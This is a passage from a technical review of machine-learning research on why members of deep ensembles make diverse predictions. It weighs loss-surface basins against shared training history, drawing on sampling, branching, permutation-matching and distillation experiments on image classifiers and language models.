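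The benefit of local sampling shrinks as an ensemble grows, whatever share $\beta$ of the run-to-run variance $s^2$ lies between basins. For squared error, $M$ plain members leave a variance of $s^2/M$. Averaging perfectly within each member's basin would leave $\beta s^2/M$, a reduction of $(1-\beta)s^2/M$. With 20 members, that is at most 5% of $s^2$, even if none of the variance lies between basins. A small benefit in a large ensemble therefore doesn't show that diversity within a basin is worthless.

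This explains why the benefit fades, but not why local sampling became harmful. Accuracy was almost the same at 20 members (79.2% for plain members and 79.4% for SWAG), so the difference was mostly in confidence. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each approximation to give its own network good probabilities. Averaging over members then lowers confidence further, which they suggest may leave the ensemble underconfident. They also note that their Gaussian approximations are crude and that the Laplace versions vary only the last layer.

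Two further checks support this reading. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference, but narrowing the Gaussians nearly always lowered the loss. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, Gaussians of intermediate width beat both full-width Gaussians and plain members, most clearly in ensembles of 5 and 10. The shifted centres may account for part of this improvement.

Even in ensembles of 10 and 20, local samples were still slightly better for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but they had a higher loss on ordinary test data. When an ensemble can have many members, another training run is usually the better choice. As evidence about basins, though, the experiment has the same weakness as other searches around trained networks, because a poor sampler can miss existing diversity.

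### Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a much better sampler, but it requires enormous computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, simulates the particle sliding over the posterior surface, and records its position at intervals. Given unlimited time, the recorded networks follow the true posterior. One continuous run, called a chain, is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks.

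In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran three chains from different random starts for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and kept 240 networks from each. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. To see whether one chain had covered as much as all three, they divided the variance of the pooled samples by the average variance within a chain. A ratio of 1 means the other chains add no variance.

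The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for about 98% in a second experiment on film reviews. At a ratio of 1.1, only about 9% of the pooled variance is between chains, so if each chain stood for one basin, $\beta$ would be below 0.09 for most predictions. However, the ratio was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not merged. With total computation fixed, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. On some test images, the probability of the correct class swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 within a single chain.

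Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with very diverse functions. But these regions are not basins in the straight-line sense. When the team plotted the posterior on the plane through three networks from one chain, the networks appeared to sit on three separate peaks, so the chain had evidently travelled between them by a curved route. This is strong evidence against the idea that diversity requires regions with no low-loss route between them. It goes beyond the earlier work on curved paths because a sampler found these routes without being given their endpoints. It doesn't show whether networks joined by a straight line of low loss can be equally diverse. No test can prove that the chains found all the important regions, since most of the posterior probability could lie somewhere none of them reached.

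The same runs also test the Bayesian explanation of deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 89.6% accurate, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 separately initialized networks and 83.4% for a single network. The ensemble chose the same label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 91.5% of the test images. A sampler that adds noise to the steps of gradient descent, and needs much less computation, had the same agreement rate, so by this measure the ensemble came no closer to the Bayesian prediction.

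The order reversed on corrupted images, where the ensemble averaged 77.0% and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only 70.9%, about the same as a single network. Closeness to the Bayesian average therefore cannot explain why deep ensembles do well on such images.

### Duplicate peaks and repulsive ensembles

The number of posterior peaks also overstates how many different functions a sampler needs to cover. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) point out in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that many peaks encode the same function, as permuted copies of a network do, and that a sampler wastes effort by visiting them all.

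For permutations, the redundancy is exact. A hidden layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, and the usual Gaussian prior gives them all the same probability. Let $R$ be the set of weights whose neurons stand in one fixed order, such as that of increasing bias. Every other ordering repeats the same functions with the same posterior probabilities, so

$$\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta = n!\int_R p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta.$$

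A sampler confined to $R$ could therefore reproduce the full Bayesian prediction without visiting the other copies. Different functions may still have separate peaks inside $R$, but the number of peaks alone does not make an ensemble diverse.

D'Angelo and Fortuin wanted to stop members from converging on the same solution, so they made them repel one another during training. They measured the similarity of two members with a function $k$ that is largest when their weights coincide, for example $k(\theta_i,\theta_j)=\exp(-\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/h)$, where $h$ sets the range of the repulsion. Each step of size $\epsilon$ then moves member $i$ towards higher posterior probability and away from the others:

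$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla_{\theta_i}\log p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal D) - \frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right).$$

"Repulsive Deep Ensembles Are Bayesian" shows that an ensemble whose members repel each other converges to the true posterior as the number of members grows without limit. A second version of the method measures similarity between the members' outputs on a batch of training examples, so members with similar but not identical outputs repel each other even when their weights are far apart.

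The two versions let us compare spreading out weights with spreading out predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained 50 small networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and 20 residual networks on CIFAR-10. The disagreement ratio below is the members' disagreement on images from a different dataset divided by their disagreement on ordinary test images.

| Ensemble | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST disagreement ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disagreement ratio |
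|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion | 91.12% | 6.39 | 85.55% | 1.67 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.24% | 6.38 | 85.90% | 1.66 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 91.26% | 6.89 | 84.89% | 1.75 |

Pushing the outputs apart raised the ratio on both datasets, while pushing the weights apart left it almost unchanged. Another way of computing the weight repulsion raised the ratio somewhat on FashionMNIST, to 6.61. The ratio is an imperfect measure because it also rises when members agree more on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the extra diversity came with lower accuracy. Researchers have since applied repulsion to members' internal features and to how their outputs respond to changes in the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

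### What the formal link to variational inference proves

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive ensembles and Bayesian methods from one problem. Instead of looking for a single best set of weights, they look for the distribution $Q$ over weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \lambda\,D(Q,P).$$

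Here $\ell$ is the loss, $P$ is a reference distribution such as the prior, and $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. When $\ell$ is a suitable loss, $D$ is the KL divergence, and $\lambda=1$, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Variational inference solves the same problem but restricts $Q$ to simple distributions, such as a single Gaussian. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives deep ensembles, because without the second term each member minimizes the loss independently.

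Wild and colleagues then prove where the members end up. Suppose the loss has countably many separate minima $m_1, m_2,\dots$, and let $\Theta_i$ be the set of starting weights from which descent leads to $m_i$. If the starting weights follow a distribution $Q_0$, a member ends at $m_i$ with probability $Q_0(\Theta_i)$, regardless of how deep that minimum is. If 70% of random starts lead to a mediocre minimum and 30% to an excellent one, a large ensemble will have about 70% of its members in the mediocre one, whereas the posterior could put nearly all its probability near the excellent one. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense. Wilson and Izmailov had argued that this matters little, since one can estimate the Bayesian average well without sampling from the posterior.

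The corrections recommended on theoretical grounds made no consistent difference in practice. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with ensembles that add noise, or noise and repulsion, on eight regression datasets. Plain ensembles had the best average score on three, noise alone on three, and noise with repulsion on two. They attribute this to a network having far more minima than an ensemble has members. In their account, members that start independently each fall into a different minimum and stay there, so noise and repulsion barely change where they end up.

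The theorem cannot show that those different minima are the source of predictive diversity. It concerns weights, not predictions, so two of its minima may be permuted copies of one network that make identical predictions. It also assumes that all runs entering the same region of attraction end at the same point. Variance within a region is then zero, and $\beta=1$ by assumption. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that the minima of real networks typically form a continuum. For instance, the minima of the two-weight linear model form a straight valley, and all the differences between members' predictions arise inside it.

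## Experiments that split one training run into two

Networks trained from separate random starts differ in their starting weights, their training history and, nearly always, their basins, so comparing them cannot show which of these makes their predictions differ. Splitting a single run gives more control, because two copies of a partly trained network share everything up to the split.

### The branching design

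Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised this kind of experiment to find out when training commits a network to a basin. It has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights for $t$ of its $T$ training steps.
2. Copy it, so that two networks have the same weights $\theta_t$.
3. Train both copies to step $T$ with something different between them. Either each copy gets its own random order of examples and its own random crops and flips of the images, or one copy's weights receive a small change and everything else stays identical.
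4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the finished networks, and how much their predictions or internal features differ.

Repeating this for many values of $t$ shows how the barrier and the diversity depend on the branch point. At $t=0$ the copies share only their starting weights, and at $t=T$ they are the same network.

Frankle and colleagues gave the copies different data orders and measured the barrier in classification error. They tested 30 evenly spaced networks on the line between two copies and treated the copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. When they split the run at the very start, only the copies of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, were linearly connected. For the four larger image classifiers, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Each of these became stable to training noise later in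 training, meaning that copies split from then on finished in the same basin.

| Network | Dataset | Share of training before copies stay connected | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

The ImageNet figures are for test error. On the training images, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet50, and for Inception-v3 it remained at every branch point tested.

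Frankle and colleagues tested whether the barrier vanishes with later splits only because the copies have less time to drift apart. They trained the copies of ResNet20 and VGG-16 for a full $T$ steps after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so they depended on the state of the network at the split and not on the training time remaining.

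Networks settle into a basin early enough that copies split at that point still have much of their training left and can move far apart within the basin. When copies of ResNet20 and VGG-16 split at the stable point, the final distance between them was more than half the distance a network covers in its whole training run. Lion and colleagues later built their single-basin ensembles by branching just after this point.

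### Disagreement when the barrier disappears

If diversity depended on barriers, disagreement should fall sharply at the branch point where the barrier vanishes. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the two copies classified differently. In ordinary networks, the count was about the same wherever they split the run, apart from a gradual decline at the latest branch points for some versions of ResNet20. They saw "no relationship" between the count and the barrier, even though the barrier for ResNet20 and VGG-16 had fallen from the level of random guessing to almost nothing. This is strong evidence against the claim that diversity requires different basins. But it was a side result, and they didn't build ensembles from the copies to see whether the disagreement was useful.

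Sparse networks behaved differently. Frankle and colleagues made them by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their values at step $t$ and training again. With about 17% of its weights left, ResNet20 became stable after 500 steps, or 0.8% of training. Two copies split at step 0 had error rates of about 11% and disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Copies split at step 1,000, after the network had become stable, had an error rate of 8.5% and disagreed on about 350 images. The ratio of disagreement to error therefore fell from 1.0 to about 0.4.

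Of the branching experiments, this one provides the best evidence for the common belief. The copies shared less than 2% of their training, which seems too little to explain such a large drop unless the first few hundred steps have a disproportionate effect. But moving the reset point also changed which weights survived and how accurate the sparse network became, so the two pairs differed in more than their basins.

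Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the barrier and the disagreement between two copies of ordinary networks over a wide range of branch points. They divided the disagreement by the amount expected from networks with the same error rates and independent predictions, so a value of 1 means the copies' errors are uncorrelated. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier vanished if the copies split after two or three epochs out of 200. Copies in the same basin disagreed less than copies in different basins, but Fort and colleagues called the remaining diversity "non-negligible".

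Disagreement also kept falling as they moved the split later, well past the point where the barrier reached zero, so the barrier cannot explain the later decline. A falling learning rate or a lack of training time cannot explain it either, because they trained at a constant learning rate until disagreement levelled off.

The two studies are hard to reconcile in detail. Both trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found that disagreement between the copies' predictions clearly depended on the branch point, while Frankle and colleagues found that it hardly did. Both found that copies in one basin still disagree, and by more than the traditional picture of a basin as a narrow valley would suggest.

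### The source and size of the randomness

A split at step 0 can also show which kind of randomness makes runs diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of ResNet14 on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, fixing all the others. They then measured how often two networks disagreed and how much accuracy improved when they averaged the pair's predictions.

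| What differed between runs | Disagreement | Gain from averaging two networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Order of examples | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Random crops and flips | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% | 1.82 |

An ensemble whose members started with almost the same weights gained about as much as one whose members each started with new weights. The result was the same for a small language model and for a ResNet18 on ImageNet. It may not hold for every training recipe, because Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan had found that starting weights contributed more than data order.

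The reason appears to be that training amplifies small differences between networks. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the networks were 0.18 percentage points apart in accuracy after one epoch and 10.42 points apart after three. Any randomness that changes the weights, however slightly, starts this amplification, which accounts for most of the final difference.

Simpler networks amplified small changes less. On MNIST, changing one weight produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources of variation together. For a network with one convolutional hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the figures were 6.4% and 12.7%. Changing one weight in a linear classifier altered no predictions.

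The linear classifier also helps test whether barriers matter, because its loss is convex and no barrier can separate two solutions. When all the sources of randomness varied, linear classifiers still disagreed on 5.5% of images, but averaging two of them added only 0.06 points of accuracy. Models in a single basin can therefore disagree without improving the ensemble much, so the accuracy gain has to be measured as well as the disagreement.

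Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for a while before introducing randomness. When they waited 50 of 500 epochs, final accuracy varied nearly as much as with no delay, and the variation shrank only gradually with longer delays. Similar residual networks normally settle into a basin well before a tenth of the way through training, so these runs probably shared one. This is an inference, because Summers and Dinneen did not measure loss barriers between the runs. The variation in accuracy is also a poor guide to how much the runs disagree on individual images.

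### The effect of changing one weight

Do such tiny changes also send a run into another basin? In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested this by removing every source of randomness from training, so that two untouched copies would finish exactly identical. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 to step $t$, copied it and added a perturbation to one copy:

$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

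Here $\varepsilon$ is a random direction, scaled to the typical size of the network's starting weights, so $\sigma = 0.01$ means a change of about 1% of that size. Some perturbations pointed in a purely random direction, and others followed the gradient from an extra batch of examples. Both copies then trained on the same examples in the same order.

At initialization, changing a single weight slightly was enough to produce a large barrier at the end of training. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same small perturbations led to much lower barriers, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the starting size produced any barrier. The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at the start, but later in training a perturbation along the gradient produced a larger barrier than a random one of equal size. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate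 both reduced the barriers, but even together they did not remove the instability at initialization.

The barriers might have arisen only because the two copies ordered their neurons differently, as can happen between permuted copies of one network. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's weights as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, although the same kind of matching often lowers barriers between networks trained from independent starts. They conclude that the instability probably produces real differences in function and not just reordered neurons. A better matching method might still find a permutation that lowers the barriers, so the barrier they measured after matching is only an upper limit on the barrier under the best permutation.

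They looked for those differences in the networks' internal features, using a measure called angular CKA. It computes how similar the features of each pair of images are in a network's last block of layers, then compares that pattern of similarities between two networks. The result is an angle from 0 for equivalent features to $\pi/2$ for completely dissimilar ones. Earlier and larger perturbations produced larger angles, and network pairs with higher barriers also tended to have larger angles.

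For ResNets on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of the original and the perturbed copy was more accurate when the angle between them was larger, so the difference in features was useful. The pattern did not hold for vision transformers pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Kwok and colleagues suggest that averaging such models' predictions may do little more than averaging their weights would, in which case making the models more different would not help.

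Pairs with no barrier also had angles above zero. In a footnote, Kwok and colleagues say this is because linearly connected networks can perform differently on individual examples. So some diversity remains without a barrier, even in the study that links barriers to diversity most closely.

### Barriers after longer pretraining

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment on pretrained models, perturbing one of two copies during fine-tuning. A ResNet50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was very stable. When fine-tuning began from a late pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% of the starting size left no measurable barrier between the copies. The copies still ended up about 39 units apart in weight space after a 0.001% perturbation and about 40 units apart after a 1% perturbation. Amplification evidently continues inside a basin, and the size of the perturbation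 again makes little difference.

Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned published checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The final checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of five tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence implies another). They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems. They speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. Ordinary training noise can also send fine-tuned language models into different basins.

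These cases are useful because more shared training comes with higher barriers, the reverse of the usual pattern. Copies from the final MultiBERT checkpoint should therefore differ most on those two tasks if barriers drive diversity, and least if shared training suppresses it. On QNLI, higher barriers did go with larger differences in features, but the timing of the perturbation also varied between those runs and could have produced the correlation. A fair test would change only the checkpoint, hold the timing fixed, and account for accuracy. On QNLI, accuracy rose from 84% with the earliest checkpoint to 91% with the last, which reduced the maximum possible disagreement.

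### Shared history as a rival explanation

In most branching experiments, splitting the run earlier raises both the loss barrier between the copies and the diversity of their predictions. The two would therefore correlate even if diversity depended only on the amount of shared training.

The two-weight model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with its straight valley of solutions at $w_1=1$, shows how this can happen without any barriers. Suppose that each training step also adds an independent random amount with variance $q$ to $w_2$. If two copies split at step $t$, the difference between their final predictions at $(1,1)$ has variance

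$$\mathrm{Var}(f-f') = 2q(T-t).$$

Splitting at the start gives a diversity of $2qT$, and splitting at time $t$ loses a fraction $t/T$ of it. Diversity plotted against the branch point would therefore slope downwards, as it does for real networks, even though the barrier is zero at every branch point.

The most precise measurements of this loss come from language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained models that predict text one byte at a time and split the runs at four points. They measured diversity by how much the loss falls when members' probabilities are combined by the geometric mean, and compared it with the value for fully independent runs. The share of diversity lost was close to

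$$0.857\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

By this formula, sharing the first 0.5% of training removes 8% of the diversity, sharing the first eighth removes 34%, and sharing half removes 63%. The formula must fail near the end of training, because it predicts a loss of 85.7% for copies that share all their training, when such copies are identical and have no diversity left. Compared with the two-weight model, sharing early steps removes far more diversity than their share of training would suggest. This may be because early steps determine the basin, or because they determine which features the network learns first.

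The losses follow a smooth curve, with no sudden drop where copies might begin to share a basin. But four branch points could easily be too few to show such a drop, and the main results give correlations between the copies' weights instead of barriers. Those correlations rose steadily as the split moved later.

The formula still limits $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance that lies between basins, because $\beta$ cannot exceed the share explained by a history that fixes the basin. The image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues settled into a basin between 1.5% and 20% of the way through training. If the language models did too, the loss of diversity at that point would be between 13% and 42%, and $\beta$ could be no larger than that loss. This estimate is rough because the diversity measure only approximates variance and the language models may settle at a different time, but even 42%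 is far below the value near 1 that the strong claim needs.

Varying the perturbation at a fixed branch point does not remove the problem, even though the copies then share the same number of training steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, larger perturbations at a given step led to higher barriers and greater differences in features. But a large perturbation also damages what the copy has already learned. The copy has to relearn it and may do so differently, so it inherits less from the shared training.

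Reordering one copy's neurons at the split would change the barrier without this side effect. If both copies then trained with independent data orders, they would end up with a high barrier between them but, on average, exactly the same diversity as an ordinary pair split at the same step. To explain diversity by basins, researchers would have to show that the barriers remaining after the best possible matching of neurons affect diversity among copies that inherited equally much from the shared run.

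## Ensembles confined to a single basin

Branching experiments usually compare two copies of a network, and many never average the copies' predictions. A more practical question for people who build ensembles is how accurate an ensemble of five networks can be if all five must share a basin. Lion and colleagues built such ensembles in several ways and compared each with an ordinary deep ensemble.

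### Checkpoints and branches from one run

The experiments used a ResNet20 and a small vision transformer with six attention layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The transformers were trained from scratch, because pretraining would have given every member a common start. If a single network trains for $T$ epochs, each five-member ensemble gets $5T$ epochs in total, so no ensemble can perform better just by training longer. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, $T$ is 190.

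The simplest single-basin ensemble takes all its members from one long training run. The learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 over the first $T$ epochs and then stays there, and the run saves a network every $T$ epochs. The low, constant rate should keep the network in one basin while its weights continue to change, whereas snapshot ensembles raise the rate between saves to push the network out of its basin.

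The second kind branches five runs from one partly trained network, just after the stable point from which separate runs stay linearly connected. For ResNet20, the runs branched at epoch 10 of 110 on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100 and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet. Each branch then trains on the examples in a different order. Every member gets as much training as an independent network, but the ensemble runs the shared epochs only once. On CIFAR-100 it needs 790 epochs in total, compared with 950 for the deep ensemble.

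The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet20 ensembles in percent and their joint connectivity in percentage points. Joint connectivity is the accuracy of random mixtures of the members' weights minus the accuracy of the members.

| Dataset | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, checkpoints | Accuracy, branches | Connectivity, deep ensemble | Connectivity, checkpoints | Connectivity, branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
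| CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 94.00 | 94.17 | −71.74 | +1.48 | −0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.15 | 74.95 | 75.92 | −68.16 | +3.30 | +0.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.85 | 58.36 | 59.83 | −53.78 | +2.80 | +0.75 |

Both kinds of single-basin ensemble are jointly connected. The positive values mean that mixing the members' weights gives a better network than a typical member. This is common for networks near the edge of a wide basin, since their average lies closer to the middle.

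On CIFAR-10 the three ensembles are nearly equal, but single networks already reach 93%, which leaves little to gain. On CIFAR-100, where the deep ensemble's members average 73.44%, the checkpoint ensemble falls 3.2 points short of the deep ensemble and the branch ensemble falls 2.2 points short. On Tiny ImageNet the shortfalls are 4.5 and 3.0 points.

Lion and colleagues also varied when the members branched from shared training. On CIFAR-100, members that branched later were better connected, but their predictions had lower variance and lower Jensen-Shannon divergence. They describe this as a trade-off between connectivity and diversity, and think it is probably the main cause of the accuracy gap. Shared training could also explain the pattern, because members that branch later have more training in common.

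### Permuting a finished ensemble

Lion and colleagues then took up the easier problem of finding an equivalent of an already trained deep ensemble inside a single basin. Permuting each member's neurons would be the ideal method because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

They first used the weight-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues to align each of the other four members with the first. They then changed the objective to align each member with all the others at once, going through the members in random order and repeating until nothing changed. For each member, the method solves one matching problem per layer, pairing its neurons with those of the other four networks jointly.

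Neither version came close to joint connectivity. Matching to one reference improved the CIFAR-10 value from −71.7 to −25.8, and matching to all members improved it to −14.6. The best values were −41.0 on CIFAR-100 and −44.5 on Tiny ImageNet. A random mixture of the jointly matched networks would therefore score about 78% on CIFAR-10, 32% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on Tiny ImageNet.

Lion and colleagues conclude that permutations cannot bring an ordinary deep ensemble into a single basin, but their experiment does not establish this. The matching methods are approximate, and width matters, since zero-barrier pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10 have so far needed very wide networks. The result is still a practical setback for the permutation conjecture because people typically ensemble five networks of ordinary size.

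### Distilling members from other basins

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lion and colleagues took the first member of a deep ensemble, went back to its weights at the stable point, and trained a student from there for each teacher $\theta_j$ in another basin. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\theta_j}(x_i)\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta}(x_i)\big)-\gamma\,\log p_{\theta}(y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

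The first term penalises differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct label $y_i$. $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. At $\gamma = 1$ the first term vanishes and the method reduces to plain branching. Lion and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.2$, which puts most of the weight on matching the teacher.

The temperature $\tau$ softens the probabilities. A network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by $\tau$ before this conversion gives $p^{\tau}$. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 normally give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. With $\tau = 3$, the value used here, they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student then learns much more about how the teacher distributes probability among the wrong classes. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller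 gradients that softening produces.

This loss does not reward closeness to the other students' weights, but the common starting point was enough to leave the students jointly connected, with values of −0.64 on CIFAR-10, +0.39 on CIFAR-100 and −1.35 on Tiny ImageNet.

The distilled ResNet20 ensemble reached 77.56% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 0.6 points below the deep ensemble. It reached 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the deep ensemble's 62.85%, and matched it on CIFAR-10. It was also about as robust as the deep ensemble to fog, frost, blur and similar corruptions of CIFAR-100 images.

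The gap was wider for the vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble scored 59.88%, the branches 57.81% and the distilled ensemble 58.70%. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 44.05%, 39.50% and 42.31%, so distillation closed about three fifths of the gap, leaving 1.7 points. Lion and colleagues acknowledge that the results are less clear for such networks, whose design builds in fewer assumptions about images.

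This method is pointless as a way to build ensembles because it requires training the deep ensemble first. Lion and colleagues offer it as an existence proof. They conjecture that any basin already contains at least some of the knowledge found in other basins, but that training cannot easily find it without learning from networks in those basins.

### Ensemble gains at equal member accuracy

An ensemble can be accurate because its members differ or because each member is good, and distillation is known to improve single networks. On CIFAR-100, the distilled members averaged 75.33% accuracy, almost two points more than ordinary members. Their ensemble reached 77.56%, a gain of 2.23 points over the member average, which is less than half the deep ensemble's gain of 4.71 points.

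A fair comparison needs members of equal accuracy. As a control, Lion and colleagues trained an ordinary deep ensemble, with separate starts, on the same distillation loss. Its members averaged 75.20% and the ensemble reached 78.42%, a gain of 3.22 points. The single-basin ensemble, whose members were equally accurate, achieved about 69% of that gain.

The same subtraction gives the gain for every published setting, although these gains are not reported directly. All gains are in percentage points, and "share kept" is the single-basin gain divided by the gain from separate basins.

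| Network and dataset | Separate basins | One basin | Share kept | Separate basins, distilled | One basin, distilled | Share kept, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 87% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 4.71 | 2.39 | 51% | 3.22 | 2.23 | 69% |
| ResNet20, Tiny ImageNet | 7.49 | 4.03 | 54% | 4.64 | 3.92 | 84% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 2.67 | 1.68 | 63% | 1.90 | 1.41 | 74% |
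| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 4.97 | 2.91 | 59% | 3.72 | 2.58 | 69% |
| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 8.48 | 4.14 | 49% | 5.92 | 3.85 | 65% |

Members' average accuracy differs by less than half a point within each plain pair and by less than 0.2 points within each distilled pair, so member accuracy cannot explain the differences in gain. Ensembles from separate basins do better in all twelve comparisons, but the distilled ResNet20 result on CIFAR-10 is inconclusive because the 0.12-point difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

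In all six settings, distillation slightly lowered the gain from averaging members inside the basin. The improvement in the single-basin ensembles therefore came from better individual members.

This weakens the conclusion that Lion and colleagues drew from their control. Distillation hardly changed the accuracy of ordinary deep ensembles (from 78.15% to 78.42% on CIFAR-100), so they inferred that its general benefit to single networks was unlikely to explain the improvement inside one basin. But the control's members improved from 73.44% to 75.20%, about as much as the single-basin members. The ensemble's accuracy barely rose because its gain over its members shrank from 4.71 to 3.22 points, which cancelled most of their improvement. In the single basin, the gain was smaller to begin with and could shrink less, so the members' improvement raised the ensemble's accuracy.

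Their reading may still be partly right. Distillation removed about a third of the CIFAR-100 gain in separate basins but only 7% in the single basin. The obvious explanation is that having a different teacher for each student offset some of the loss in the single basin. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of learned features. Each student would keep the features already learned at the shared starting point and add some of its own teacher's. A sharper control would have given all five branches the same outside teacher, or teachers from their own basin. If the ensemble had done just as well, knowledge from several other basins would not explain the benefit.

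These results can be used to estimate $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance that lies between basins. If accuracy gains behaved like reductions in squared error, and the members had nothing in common but their basin, the share of the gain kept would be $1-\beta$. The plain ensembles kept 49% to 72%, which would put $\beta$ between 0.28 and 0.51. These values are better read as upper limits, because the members also share up to 23% of their training. The estimate is rough because accuracy isn't squared error, but a value near 1 appears to be ruled out.

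Shared training could account for much of the loss by itself. The formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to branched byte-level language models uses only the fraction of training that members share. It predicts that the ResNet20 branches keep 71%, 57% and 55% of their diversity on the three datasets, and they kept 72%, 51% and 54% of the gain. Such close agreement may be luck, because the formula was fitted to language models and the ResNet20 branches are image classifiers. The transformers lost more than the formula predicts, and the formula does not exclude a role for basins.

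### Lines and simplexes of trained networks

Branching and distillation don't control how far apart members end up within their basin. A more direct approach is to train a whole connected region of weight space and push its corners apart. Wortsman and colleagues do this by training a line of networks, with a penalty that keeps the weights at its two ends nearly perpendicular.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether two linearly connected networks could form a better ensemble than two independently trained ones without being individually more accurate. They trained a line of networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs, using WideResNet50, a large image classifier. They then took two networks just beyond the ends of the line, at positions −0.05 and 1.05, where accuracy had dropped to the level of ordinary training or below. The ensemble of these two networks outperformed an ensemble of two independently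 trained ones. Since better members cannot explain this result, it is the cleanest counterexample among trained networks to the claim that diversity requires different basins. However, Wortsman and colleagues present it only as one case, and the line was trained for 300 epochs, against 100 for each independent network.

Starting the two ends from separate random weights seems to matter little. When Wortsman and colleagues gave both ends the same initial weights, the distance and angle between them were almost the same after a few epochs as with separate starts. The penalty accounts for most of the distance. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the ends finished 127 units apart with the penalty and 40 without it, compared with 173 for independent networks. Networks along one line could score similarly on clean ImageNet photographs but differ when the photographs had artificial snow or reduced contrast.

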